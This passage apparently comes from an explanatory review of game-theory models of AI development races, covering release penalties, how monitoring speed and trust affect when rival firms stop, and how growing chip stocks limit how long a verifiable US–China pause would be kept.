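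Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. In this example, a penalty of more than 40 for releasing an untested system would make waiting the better choice in every column, because only the lab that releases pays it. If the winner had to give the loser more than a quarter of the market, a lab would no longer gain by releasing its system while its rival waited. A penalty has to deter the release itself, because no court could collect damages if the release killed everyone.

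In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop for good. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where each would be content to stop if the other did too, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and follow. If the firms learn too slowly that the other has stopped, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

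Trust also matters, because each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race, and somewhat better monitoring can make matters worse because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Much faster monitoring removes this problem.

Monitoring may also have to improve over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of computer chips keep growing. One country starts six months behind the other. It would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. After two years of the pause, it has enough additional chips to catch up in less than six months. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, it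 needs closer monitoring, and the burden of that monitoring eventually outweighs the benefits of the agreement.

With Gan's illustrative figures, the two countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. This rises to about 25 months if both also do safety research that the other can verify, and to about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, they have no reason to start. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years from 2035, which is longer than any of these periods. Because the growing stock of chips limits how long the agreement lasts, a pause that also limited new chips would probably last longer, although inspectors would then have to watch chip factories as well as data centres.
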